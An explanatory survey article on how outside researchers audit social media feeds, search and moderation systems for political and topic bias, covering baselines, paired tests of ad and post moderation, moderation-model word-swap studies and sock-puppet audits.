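# External audits of political and topic bias in platform ranking and moderation

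## What an outside audit tests and what counts as bias

An external audit is a test of a platform by people who can see its inputs and outputs but not its code, internal data or logs. Researchers and journalists use these audits to find out whether social media feeds, search engines and AI assistants favour some political views or topics and hold back others. They test both ranking and moderation. Ranking is the automated choice and ordering of what a user sees in a feed, search results or an AI answer. Moderation is the decision to remove, label, restrict or demote posts and accounts under the platform's rules. Demoting a post or account, which users often call shadow banning, means showing it to fewer people without telling its author.

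Platforms are accused of political bias both for and against conservatives. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into alleged censorship of conservatives, while according to other reports right-leaning accounts received outsized reach. Company heads usually answer that their platforms are neutral. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) collects several such statements, including one that Google's Sundar Pichai made to Congress in 2018. To judge these competing claims, one needs to know roughly how the systems work and what would count as bias, which is harder to determine.

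### How a platform builds a feed

Large platforms build their feeds in broadly the same stages. The system first gathers candidate posts, because scoring every post for every user would take too long. Meta's *SilverTorch* (2026), an engineering post about the company's recommendation software, describes this step as cutting millions of reels and photos down to thousands in under 100 milliseconds. Outsiders know more about the later stages at X (Twitter until 2023), which has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that X released in 2025 and found that the For You feed starts from about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest are posts by strangers, found by about 35 separate sources that use models of the user's interests and interactions.

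Next the system predicts engagement. For each candidate, a model estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on; the 2025 code has 15 such predictions. X published code for a newer version in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it in May. There a model adapted from Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, makes the predictions from the user's past activity. In its notes to the May release, X (2026) gives the formula that turns them into one number:

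score = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Changing the weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose one post has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, the scores are 0.30 and 0.45, so the second post ranks higher. If a reply counts only 2, the scores are 0.22 and 0.13, and the first post ranks higher. These numbers are invented, but Bekavac and Mayer recount that documentation accompanying Twitter's 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like.

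X applies rules before and after it scores posts. Its filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts the user has already seen. Other rules adjust the score. Under the default settings in the 2025 code, the system multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from a stranger and by 0.75 again if it is a reply, so a stranger's reply keeps 56.25% of its score. The system then sorts the posts, keeps the top ones, does a final check for deleted, violent or spam material, and adds advertisements. Search engines also gather and order material, and aim mainly for relevance to the query.

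### How moderation works, and where bias could enter

Moderation usually starts with either a classifier, which is trained to sort posts into categories such as spam or hate speech, or a language model that applies a written policy. Users also report posts. The software acts on some posts by itself and sends others to human reviewers, who may also hear appeals. The result can be removal, a warning label, a restriction on the account, or demotion.

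At X, ranking and moderation overlap. Bekavac and Mayer found four filters in the 2025 code that remove posts from the feed if Grok has labelled them as gore, adult content, spam or violence and X has switched on the Grok layer. The code receives only the label and does not define "spam" or "low quality". Language models have political leanings, which can carry over into tasks such as detecting hate speech, so such labels could put one side at a disadvantage without any visible rule against it.

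Bias can also enter earlier in the process. The candidate stage may draw strangers' posts from communities that lean one way. The prediction stage is trained on users' behaviour, so if one party's supporters reply more often, posts that suit them will score higher even though nobody planned it. Commercial rules can also have political effects. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors who had bought a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else, which favours one side if the buyers lean that way. The 2025 version no longer uses those explicit multipliers, though verification is still an input to the ranking model. In moderation, bias could enter through the wording of a policy, the examples used to train the classifier, the threshold for action, reviewers' judgement, or mass-reporting campaigns by opponents.

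Platforms sometimes explicitly label posts or authors by their politics. The 2025 code has a field for whether a post leans left, right or neither. A comment in the code describes the field as "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input that uses it in the release. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, pointed out that the 2023 code labelled authors as Democrats, Republicans or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Engineers fed a set of metrics about Musk's own experience into the system for testing new features. Metrics do not change anyone's feed directly, but they can influence which changes a company keeps, and a reader of the code cannot tell whether they did.

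### Treatment, outcomes and intent

"Bias" can refer to different treatment, unequal outcomes or intent, and people arguing about platforms often switch between these meanings. Different treatment means the system handles two posts or two users differently when they differ only in viewpoint. Unequal outcomes means one side gets less reach or more removals, whatever the reason. Intent means someone at the company wanted the result.

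An audit can find unequal outcomes without finding evidence of different treatment. Efstratiou and colleagues studied data from 806 US Twitter users in February 2023, comparing each user's algorithmic feed (selected and ordered by Twitter's model) with their chronological feed (followed accounts only, newest first), recorded at the same time. The algorithm increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than left-leaning ones, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. But the gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to or reposted it. This suggests the algorithm gave more visibility to accounts that posted agitating content or interacted with Musk, and that right-leaning accounts did more of both.

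How far that clears the platform of bias depends on whether the study's controls are appropriate. The study is correlational, and attention from Musk, the platform's owner, is hard to adjust for properly. If he engages mostly with one side and his engagement raises an account's reach, then adjusting for it also removes part of what a critic would call the bias.

Treatment can also differ by topic when the totals for each party are equal. A classifier might wrongly remove left-leaning posts about policing and right-leaning posts about immigration in equal numbers, and a count by party would show no difference.

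Intent is the hardest of the three to establish, and in the best historical example the company admitted it. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines built with IBM. Travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so the airline listed its own flights first. Its president told Congress that the airline had built the system to gain this preferential display. In 1984 US regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria.

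Few companies are so frank, and a platform can also cause harm unintentionally. Sandvig and colleagues also describe the "reply girls" of 2012, YouTube uploaders who marked videos with revealing thumbnails as responses to popular topical clips so that the site would recommend them. As a result, YouTube probably suggested these videos to people who had just watched political news, which its engineers had not intended.

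An outsider can observe outcomes for the accounts or queries in the sample, and can test for different treatment by sending the system two requests that differ only in viewpoint. Researchers borrowed this method from tests for discrimination in housing and jobs. Outputs alone do not reveal intent, and Bekavac and Mayer note that black-box methods can establish how a system behaves but not why. Documents and testimony can help show intent, but code is of limited help. Sandvig and colleagues point out that a disclosed program is unlikely to contain a line instructing it to discriminate. Disclosed code may also be incomplete. In X's 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the running code depends on a model, list or setting that X had left out, including the production values of all 30 ranking weights.

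### Baselines

To say that a feed shows too much of something, one has to say compared with what. That comparison is the baseline. Amplification is how much more often content appears under the algorithm than under the baseline, and Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, calculate it like this:

amplification = (share of the content in the algorithmic feed ÷ its share under the baseline − 1) × 100%

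Zero means no difference, and a negative figure means the algorithm shows less than the baseline would.

The chronological feed is the most common baseline in studies of X, where users can switch between the two feeds. The largest such study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), was done by Twitter's own researchers. It used a randomly chosen control group of nearly two million accounts with a chronological feed, and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The comparison is easy to understand and clearly meaningful to users, but a chronological feed is not neutral, because it favors whoever posts most. Milli and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that news outlets were far more dominant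 in the chronological feed than in the engagement-based one, and that the chronological feed was open to spam. Morosini and colleagues also acknowledge, of their own study, that the algorithmic feed includes strangers' posts and the chronological feed does not, so the ratio measures the whole effect of switching feeds and cannot isolate the effect of ordering. Stray and colleagues (2022) observe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a chronological feed makes little sense on YouTube or Google News.

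Another possible baseline is predicted engagement, meaning the feed users would see if the system ranked posts only by how likely users were to engage with them. Any difference from the real feed then comes from the boosts, penalties and filters applied on top, which is where many people would look for deliberate bias. Outsiders normally can't compute this baseline because the platform holds the predictions. A researcher could train a substitute model, but its errors would then look like bias. Even the platform has no single version of this baseline, since the result depends on how much weight a reply gets relative to a like.

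A supply baseline compares a side's share of what users see with its share of everything available. Stray and colleagues doubt that the raw quantity of posts is a neutral baseline, because flooding a platform with posts can lower measured amplification while raising actual distribution. For example, a party that writes 1,000 of 10,000 posts and gets 10% of views has an amplification of zero. If it then adds 1,000 near-copies, its share of supply rises to about 18%. If its share of views rises to only 12%, its measured amplification falls to about -34%, because its share of views is now 34% below its share of supply.

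Researchers can avoid the question of the correct share by setting up two accounts that differ only in political leaning. They then check whether the left-leaning account gets as much left-leaning content as the right-leaning account gets right-leaning content. Content that favours a user's own side is called co-partisan, and content that favours the other side is called cross-partisan. The finding of a Republican skew on TikTok in the 2024 US campaign comes from this kind of comparison. The method's weakness is that the two sides may differ in what they post. If one side produces more videos, or more popular ones, identical rules will give the two accounts different amounts of co-partisan content.

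Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, used a variant on X, with accounts that followed both sides evenly as the baseline. They counted how often an author appeared per 1,000 tweets in each group's feeds and added 1 to both averages before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero when an author never appeared in the balanced feeds. An author who averages 5 appearances per 1,000 tweets in left-leaning accounts' feeds and 2 in balanced accounts' feeds scores (6 ÷ 3 − 1) × 100%, or 100%. Without the added 1, the score would be 150%, because small counts make such ratios sensitive to details of the formula.

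The direction of the bias an audit finds can depend on which baseline it uses. Suppose, as an invented example, that every political post in a user's feed leans either left or right. Of the political posts from accounts the user follows, 40% lean right. Ranking by predicted engagement alone would produce a feed with 55% right-leaning posts, but the feed shows 50%.

| Baseline | Right-leaning share under the baseline | Calculation | Result for the right |
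|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 40% | 50 ÷ 40 − 1 | amplified by 25% |
| Predicted engagement | 55% | 50 ÷ 55 − 1 | demoted by about 9% |
| Equal shares (50/50) | 50% | 50 ÷ 50 − 1 | level with the left |

Two critics and the company can describe the same feed differently without any of them making an arithmetic mistake. A left-wing critic can truthfully report that the algorithm amplifies the right by a quarter, and a right-wing critic with a leaked copy of the engagement predictions can truthfully report that the company holds the right back. The company can say the feed is perfectly balanced.

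The 25% increase is also a rise of only ten percentage points. A relative increase can make a small change sound large. For example, content that goes from 1% of a feed to 2% has doubled, yet most users would hardly notice. One user's 50/50 feed also can't settle the mirror-image comparison, which needs a second user. If the second user's followed accounts post 40% left-leaning content, the platform has treated the two users alike if 50% of the posts this user sees are left-leaning, but not if 60% are.

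### Is following engagement neutral?

The widest disagreement is over whether a feed that gives people what they engage with needs any further defence. Phillips-Brown quotes two influential people who thought it does not. When the US Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, a case about YouTube's recommendations of videos favouring the terrorist group ISIS, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that an algorithm was neutral if it worked the same way for those videos as for ones about rice pilaf. A Facebook product director had said in 2016 that the company wanted to show people what interested them most and did not want to add its own point of view. If they are right, the audience is responsible for any surplus of right-leaning posts that arises because those posts get more replies. Efstratiou and colleagues discuss a related objection to audits themselves, which is that algorithms learn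 from users' preferences, so a study that does not account for those preferences cannot show what the algorithm added.

*Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023) simulates a social network to measure the effects of engagement-based ranking, using a chronological feed as the "neutral" recommender for comparison.

Phillips-Brown gives the most careful argument against platforms using neutrality as a defense. In this account, a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no part in its results. The aim of a search engine is relevance, which has several dimensions, such as how closely a page is about the query, how prominent its subject is and how much information it offers. The aim of relevance does not determine how to weigh these dimensions against each other, so something else has to. If a search engine gives prominence a heavy weight, a small political party that few people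 have heard of will rank low, even if nobody at the company has a view about it. The party has a fair complaint because the company could just as well have chosen other weights. It would have no such complaint if its pages were less relevant under every possible weighting.

The same reasoning applies to feeds, where likes, replies and watching time can each be used to measure interest but do not always agree. Engagement is also an imperfect sign of what people want. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured emotional and hostile posts, which users did not necessarily say they preferred.

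This seems enough to establish that a platform is responsible for its weights. It does not make the chronological feed the right standard, since ordering by time is also a choice and favors some posts over others. Nor does it make an unplanned skew equivalent to deliberate suppression. Phillips-Brown distinguishes cases where an outside value only breaks a tie in relevance, which is unavoidable, from cases where it pushes a less relevant result above a more relevant one, which companies can avoid. The European Union found that Google had done the latter for its own shopping service. Part of the disagreement is also about definitions, since Thomas was describing the absence of different treatment, while most critics of engagement ranking are talking about outcomes. It makes sense for an audit to name its baseline in the same sentence as the result and, where possible, to report results against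 more than one. A company's own promises can help auditors choose a baseline. If it says that it ranks only by users' interests, predicted engagement is a fair standard, provided somebody can get the data.

### Kinds of audit

In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues classified audits into five designs. Researchers still build on this classification, as Bandy did in *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the field. The table lists the five designs, then paired tests, which Sandvig and colleagues discuss as the ancestor of the five, and studies of public records.

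| Kind of audit | What the researcher controls | What the researcher observes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Nothing in the live system | Whatever code the platform discloses | Behaviour also depends on data and settings outside the code |
| Noninvasive user audit | Who takes part | Users' answers, or recordings of what they saw | No experiment, so causes stay uncertain; hard to recruit a representative sample |
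| Scraping audit | The queries and their timing | Search results or public pages | No random assignment; queries may not resemble real use |
| Sock-puppet audit | An invented user's profile and behaviour | What the platform shows that account | The account may not behave like a real person |
| Crowdsourced audit | The tasks given to recruited people | The results they send back | Cost; little control over each person's history |
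| Paired test | The one trait that differs between two requests | The decision on each request | Covers only the cases the researcher sends |
| Public records | Nothing | View counts, removals and similar data | Many rival explanations for any gap |

A code audit needs material from inside the company, so it is not strictly an external audit. Code audits are also rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code directly, and that one did not concern a recommendation system.

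The other designs usually involve a tradeoff between control and realism. Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising, partly because they expected researchers who ran fake accounts to face legal trouble. Recordings from real users capture actual feeds, but Morosini and colleagues stress how hard it is to separate the effects of a person's politics, habits and past recommendations. Sock puppets make that separation easier but are somewhat artificial. A paired test gives the clearest evidence of different treatment because only the viewpoint changes. It suits moderation better than ranking because a platform accepts or rejects a post or an advertisement in a single decision, whereas a feed depends on everything the account has done before.

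## Matched posts and ads: paired tests of moderation

Researchers began using paired tests in the 1970s to study discrimination, including in rental housing. Two people with similar incomes and histories asked about the same flat, and the researchers compared the answers they got. The method became more common in the 2000s, after the sociologist Devah Pager used it to show that US employers discriminated by race. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021) recounts this history. In her first study, Pager had male testers apply for jobs and varied only their race and whether their CVs included a criminal record.

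Two actors never behave in exactly the same way, so other researchers sent employers written applications only. In a well-known 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan edited real CVs and gave them names that employers would read as white or Black. But some distinctively Black American names also suggest a poorer background, so an employer who ignores the applicant may be reacting to class. Political messages have the same problem, and it is usually worse.

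On a platform, the test goes like this:

1. Write a set of messages that the platform's rules clearly allow, each with one part that can change, such as the name of a party.
2. Fill in that part both ways and keep the length, tone, picture and link the same.
3. Assign the versions to accounts at random and randomise the order of posting, so that neither side gets the older accounts or the quieter hours.
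4. Record what happens to each message (published, held, labelled or removed) under a rule fixed in advance.
5. Compare the rejection rates of the two versions.

Suppose a researcher sends 100 such pairs. The platform accepts both versions in 88 pairs, rejects both in 4, rejects only the left-wing version in 6, and rejects only the right-wing version in 2. The rejection rates are 10% for left-wing versions and 6% for right-wing versions, a gap of four percentage points. All the evidence about viewpoint comes from the 8 pairs in which the platform accepted one version and rejected the other.

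The main advantage of paired tests over studies of real messages is that the auditor controls the messages. Matias and colleagues give the example of two candidates, one of whom is better at online advertising. Fewer of that candidate's ads would break the rules, so someone comparing the two campaigns' removal rates could mistake the difference for favouritism.

### Political ad rules at Facebook and Google

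Russian actors bought Facebook ads on subjects such as gun control and immigration to influence American voters in 2016. In 2018, Facebook and Google began requiring election advertisers to confirm who they were. Facebook also applied the requirement to ads about "issues of national importance", a category that the US Federal Election Commission had left unrestricted because it is hard to define. The press soon reported that Facebook had blocked ads for veterans' pages, LGBTQ events and Bush's baked beans, a brand that shares its name with two presidents.

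Matias and colleagues turned these reports into an experiment. They created ads that had nothing to do with the election but that a reviewer, human or automated, might mistake for election ads. Their software generated three kinds:

- **Music albums.** The software took the names of candidates for Congress from official election data, and the team added candidates for governor from Wikipedia. It then searched a retailer's catalogue for albums by artists with the same surnames and produced an ad with the album cover and a line recommending the "one and only" artist of that name.
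- **National parks.** The software matched parks to voting districts and urged people to visit each one before climate change destroyed it. These ads linked to government websites, and the researchers treated them as left-leaning.
- **Veterans Day parades.** These ads named a local parade and asked readers to respect the military. The researchers treated them as right-leaning.

Seven volunteers, all US citizens, posted the ads. Some worked from the United States and paid in dollars. The others had foreign browser settings, internet addresses, bank accounts and currencies, which a platform might treat as signs of foreign interference. The software gave each volunteer a mix of ad types and target locations. The volunteers opened advertiser accounts, set up Facebook pages that suited the ads, and set a budget of one dollar or pound a day for 48 hours. They then recorded whether the platform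 refused to run each ad under its election rules. The team registered its analysis code before collecting data.

Between September 17 and October 10, 2018, the volunteers posted 477 ads. Google ran all 239 ads it received, while Facebook blocked 10 of 238, or 4.2%.

| Ads posted to Facebook | Number posted | Number blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albums, surname of a Democratic candidate | 79 | 0 | 0% |
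| Albums, surname of a Republican candidate | 78 | 1 | 1.3% |
| National parks (left-leaning) | 40 | 7 | 17.5% |
| Veterans Day parades (right-leaning) | 41 | 2 | 4.9% |

The clearest difference was between types of ad. Facebook ran 99% of the album ads but only 89% of the park and parade ads, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The researchers found no evidence of partisan bias. Facebook blocked 8 of the 120 ads from volunteers who appeared to be in the United States and 2 of the 118 from those who appeared to be abroad. That is the reverse of what one would expect from rules against foreign interference, but the difference was not statistically significant.

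The partisan result is weaker than it sounds. The album ads make good pairs, since little changes in the text apart from the surname, but Facebook made only one error among 157 of them, too few to compare. Nearly all the errors were in the park and parade ads, where every left-leaning ad was about a park and every right-leaning ad was about a parade. Facebook blocked the park ads more than three times as often, but it could have been reacting to the government link, the mention of climate change or the left-wing tone. The difference could also be chance, since only nine ads were blocked across the two groups. Matias and colleagues warn that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, and ruling out a partisan gap of this size would take a much larger sample.

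The blocked park ads may not have been errors, since an ad that says climate change will destroy a park is arguably about an issue of national importance. The researchers appealed two of the ten decisions and Facebook reversed both, which supports their view that the blocks were errors, at least in those two cases. Facebook also changed its rules in 2019 to accommodate government advertising, though the researchers do not claim that their study caused the change.

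Google's perfect score is also ambiguous, because the platforms should have allowed all the test ads, and a company that approved everything would have scored just as well. To check for leniency, the researchers would have had to place real campaign ads without authorisation, which they decided against on legal and ethical grounds. US law bars charities, including the lead researchers' university, from campaigning for candidates. The ads might also have swayed voters, and the volunteers could have faced legal trouble or penalties on their accounts. The university's ethics board had decided that the study was outside its remit, because findings about two companies at one moment were not general enough to count as research under the federal rules. The team still obtained the volunteers' consent and limited how many people saw the ads. It also dropped a plan to have volunteers go through the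 platforms' authorisation process, because it would have put their names in public ad archives.

### Topic against viewpoint on Chinese sites

An earlier experiment did separate topic from viewpoint. *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) tested whether Chinese censors remove criticism of the government or remove anything about protests and other events that could bring crowds together, whichever side the writer takes. The censors were carrying out state policy rather than enforcing a commercial platform's own rules, but the design would suit either case.

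In 2013 the researchers opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese social media sites, including 97 of the country's top blogging sites. Native speakers wrote 1,200 unique posts. The posts about protest covered four current events, including a village's fight over farmland taken for a golf course and the release of an album by the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. The other posts covered widely discussed government matters unrelated to protest, such as a stock market crash and fines for driving through yellow lights. For each subject, some posts supported the government and others criticised it. The same assistants wrote all four types of post (supportive and critical, about protest and other matters), using the same keywords and 100 to 200 characters per post.

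Each account posted once about a protest and once about another subject, because praising and attacking the government over the same event would have looked odd. It either supported the government on the protest and criticised it on the other subject, or did the reverse. The researchers randomised this choice, the order of the two posts and the events they covered. They then checked from computers inside and outside China whether each post appeared and whether it stayed up.

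Posts about protest events were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear than posts about other subjects. Within a subject, it made no consistent difference whether the writer supported or criticised the government. Supportive posts disappeared more often in six of the 12 subjects and critical posts in the other six, and only one gap was clearly different from zero. The censors were suppressing a topic, which a study comparing only supporters with critics would have missed.

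The experiment also detected censorship before publication, which studies miss if they only collect public posts and check later which have vanished. Of the 100 sites, 66 held at least some posts for review before publishing them. They held 40% of the team's posts, and 63% of those never appeared. The automated step was slightly more likely to hold posts that supported the government. King and colleagues attribute this to crude keyword matching, since supporters and critics use many of the same words.

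The university's ethics board approved the work in advance, and the researchers also made it a rule to avoid disturbing what they were studying. They modelled their posts on ones already circulating. They also set up a private Chinese social media site, partly to learn how the censorship software worked by asking the vendor's support staff. However, the 1,200 posts went onto real sites, where people who had not agreed to take part could read them. The researchers withheld some details of their methods, partly to keep their large team safe.

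### Live tests on Twitch and X

More recent researchers have tried harder to keep test content away from the public. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, wanted to test a live moderation system with hate speech that nobody outside the team would see. They surveyed 43 large platforms and found two, Reddit and Twitch, that offered both closed spaces and advanced moderation tools. They chose Twitch, a live-streaming site where streamers can filter their chat with a tool called AutoMod. The team created its own streams and used bots to send and track about 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025. Most of the messages came from research collections of hateful and harmless comments.

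At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages, partly because it reacted to vocabulary, largely regardless of what the messages meant. In a smaller matched test, the researchers took 110 hateful messages that contained no slurs and had got past the filter, and changed only the name of the targeted group, replacing it with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The researchers also had a language model write harmless sentences, often educational or supportive, built around 20 sensitive terms. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of them at a moderate setting, although Twitch's guidelines allow such words when the intent is clearly positive.

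Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that posting the messages broke Twitch's terms of service. They shared their findings with the company before publication.

Closed streams work well where they exist, but most posts on a site like Facebook or X have an audience. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to contain test content. Its browser tool inserts invented posts and comments into a participant's own view of Reddit and stops the participant's votes and replies from reaching the site. This works for studying how people respond to posts, but it can't test moderation because Reddit's software and moderators never receive the material.

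An audit can also vary the complaint and keep the type of content the same. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X. They reported half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations under US law. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright and none of the others within three weeks, according to a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024). A difference that large is convincing even in a small sample. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a November 2026 study of intimate images made with X's chatbot, cites the experiment as evidence that reporting on X can be highly ineffective. However, the 2024 figures may no longer hold, because X has since changed its reporting process. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* lists an option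 in X's app for reports under that law, the Take It Down Act.

Neither of these tests was about party politics, but the X experiment is relevant to anyone planning a political test. A researcher who posts matched messages and waits measures only what the platform finds by itself. Moderation also depends on who complains and how, and one side's supporters may complain more. To test whether the platform handles complaints evenly, a researcher could file identical reports against matched left-wing and right-wing posts. But the researcher would have to either publish abuse that breaks the rules or file false reports that take up reviewers' time. Reporting strangers' posts would be worse, since a stranger could lose an account.

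### Matched texts and moderation models

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by sending texts directly to a moderation model. Several companies sell access to such models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The researcher submits a sentence and gets back a score, often between 0 and 1, for how likely the sentence is to be hateful. Nobody else reads the sentence, and a team can test thousands of pairs in a day.

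In early work on dialect, Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that hate speech detection could be biased against African American English. Features of the dialect correlated with labels of offensive or hateful speech. Such a model can penalise a group of speakers without containing any rule about them, because the people who labelled its training examples misread how the group talks.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial services in 2024: those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Perspective, which belongs to Google's sister company Jigsaw. The matched part of their audit used 34 pairs of words, each with one term for a dominant group and one for a minority. They swapped the words within otherwise identical sentences and calculated:

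difference = score with the dominant group's term − score with the minority group's term

A negative result means the service treats the sentence as more hateful when it mentions the minority. In an invented example, "My neighbour is straight" scores 0.10 and "My neighbour is gay" scores 0.34, a difference of −0.24, which is the average that Hartmann and colleagues report for the word "gay". The team tested 25,738 pairs built from simple templates and 9,190 built from real posts. Most of the minority terms raised the score, though often only slightly. The effect was strongest and most consistent for LGBTQ terms, while Latino and Asian terms raised scores little and sometimes lowered them. Amazon's service had the largest gaps for Muslim and Jewish terms in harmless sentences, and OpenAI's had the smallest gaps overall.

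The swaps also helped to check the audit's cruder, unmatched comparison, in which Google's service had wrongly flagged a lot of harmless text about Muslims. Swapping the identity words produced no comparable gap. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that other words in those texts, such as "Islam", were responsible, but they could not fully explain why the two results differed. When they reviewed a sample of wrongly flagged texts by hand, they attributed 1% to 7% of each service's errors to dialect, while neutral sentences that only named a group made up 6% to 27%.

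These results are better evidence of topic bias than of partisan bias. A filter that flags the word "gay" will catch posts by campaigners, opponents and reporters alike, but it may still remove more posts from whichever party discusses the subject more.

A general language model's moderation decisions can also depend on the instructions it receives. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models answer a political questionnaire while playing 200,000 invented characters. The models then judged the same texts and memes as the characters with the most extreme positions. Overall accuracy barely changed, but left-wing and right-wing characters differed in how readily they called something harmful. Characters from the same side agreed with each other more, especially in the larger models. On political material, the characters also tended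 to defend their own side.

This shows that a company could tilt a language model's moderation with a few lines of instructions, and that an accuracy score might not reveal it. It doesn't show that any company has done so, or which way a model leans when it isn't assigned a persona. A researcher could test for that lean by giving the model the platform's actual policy and asking it to judge the same insult aimed first at Democrats and then at Republicans. Outsiders could not do this faithfully for X because its published code doesn't define Grok's labels.

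### Can two political messages be equal?

Hartmann and colleagues had to assume that swapping a word leaves a sentence's meaning otherwise unchanged, and that no word interacts with its context in a special way. To make these assumptions plausible, they used neutral terms and mostly short, explicit sentences. They did not try to construct matched hateful terms because they considered that too demanding. Still, the differences varied more in real posts than in the templates, because words in real posts have more context to interact with.

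Both assumptions are harder to satisfy in party politics. "The Republicans will hold a rally on Saturday" and "The Democrats will hold a rally on Saturday" are closely matched. But the claim that a party's leader has a criminal conviction may be true of one leader and false of the other, and a platform with rules on misinformation should then treat the two versions differently. Slogans about policing or immigration often have no exact counterpart, because the opposing slogan makes different factual claims, targets different people and may sound more or less threatening.

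I doubt any single pair can settle the matter, but a large set can still be informative. Researchers can ask supporters of both parties to rate the messages beforehand for hostility and accuracy, and drop pairs with uneven ratings. They can use many topics and report each one separately, so that one odd topic doesn't decide the result. They can also write messages from both viewpoints on every topic, as King and colleagues did. In the Facebook audit, half of the park ads could have mentioned climate change and the other half could have praised the park as a patriotic symbol. A gap between those halves would be much easier to interpret than one between park ads and parade ads.

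Platforms also treat identical messages differently. *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues, 2022) examined ads from the 2020 US presidential campaign and found many designs that a platform had removed in one place and left up in another. These made up 51% of the removed ads on Facebook, 75% on Google's ad network and 65% on YouTube. The companies' public archives gave no explanation. A platform might block one of two identical conservative ads, so a screenshot of a blocked conservative ad beside a similar progressive ad that got through is weak evidence of bias. A careful test includes some exact duplicates to measure how often identical messages get different decisions, then checks whether matched left-wing and right-wing messages get different decisions more often than that.

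### Does a public interface match the deployed system?

A moderation service returns a score, and the website decides how to act on it. Suppose two matched sentences score 0.55 and 0.45. A site that removes everything above 0.5 will delete only the first. One that sets the limit at 0.8 will keep both, and a third might send both to a human reviewer. The same bias in the model can therefore produce a large difference in removals or none. Jigsaw advised its customers against fully automatic removal, but Hartmann and colleagues found that most of the other services gave little guidance on choosing a limit. The companies can also change their models without notice. Hartmann and colleagues ran the swaps twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results, though they still describe their findings as a snapshot.

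A deployed system may have further layers of moderation. On Twitch, some messages appeared in neither the chat nor AutoMod's list of blocked messages. Shukla and colleagues think an undocumented filter removed them before they reached AutoMod. It apparently caught more than half of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender. Anyone who tested AutoMod alone would have misjudged what Twitch as a whole allows.

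Later stages of moderation can also correct a biased component. In the Chinese experiment, the automated step held slightly more pro-government posts, but human censors made the final decisions, and the eventual removals did not show this bias. A laboratory result is good evidence about the model and a reason to test the platform. It supports a conclusion about removals only if the researcher also knows how the platform uses the model's score.

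### Do new accounts draw extra suspicion?

Test accounts are usually new, and platforms watch new accounts closely. The forum software that King and colleagues bought let operators hold posts according to a user's internet address, previous posts, last login or points earned on the site. Twitch repeatedly banned Shukla and colleagues' bots, even though they kept to its limits on message frequency, and the team eventually created 30 developer accounts. Matias and colleagues relied on human volunteers partly to avoid rules against fake activity. But their advertiser accounts were new and their budgets tiny, and they note that platforms might review ads with larger budgets more closely.

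Random assignment spreads this suspicion equally across both versions, so it can't create a false partisan gap, but it can still change the size of a real one. If a platform rejects nearly everything from new accounts, it will reject both versions, and the test will miss a difference that established users would face. If the platform only applies a stricter limit to new accounts, the test may find a gap that ordinary users never experience. In both cases the result applies to new accounts, and the researcher has to argue that it extends to others.

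An account's first post can also affect what happens to its second, because a rejected post may put the account under closer watch or get it blocked. The order therefore needs to be random, and researchers should report how many accounts they lost on each side. King and colleagues lost some posts this way and found that the losses were almost unrelated to the posts' content. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by asking volunteers to post from accounts they have used for years. This would make the results more realistic, but volunteers who were banned would lose their own accounts.

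## Sock-puppet accounts and the TikTok election audit

A feed depends on an account's whole history, so researchers have to control that history to test the feed. They do this with sock-puppet accounts, which imitate users. In a step called seeding, they give each new account a set history of views, searches or follows, so that the platform infers a political leaning. They then record what the platform recommends, label the recordings by party and compare the groups.

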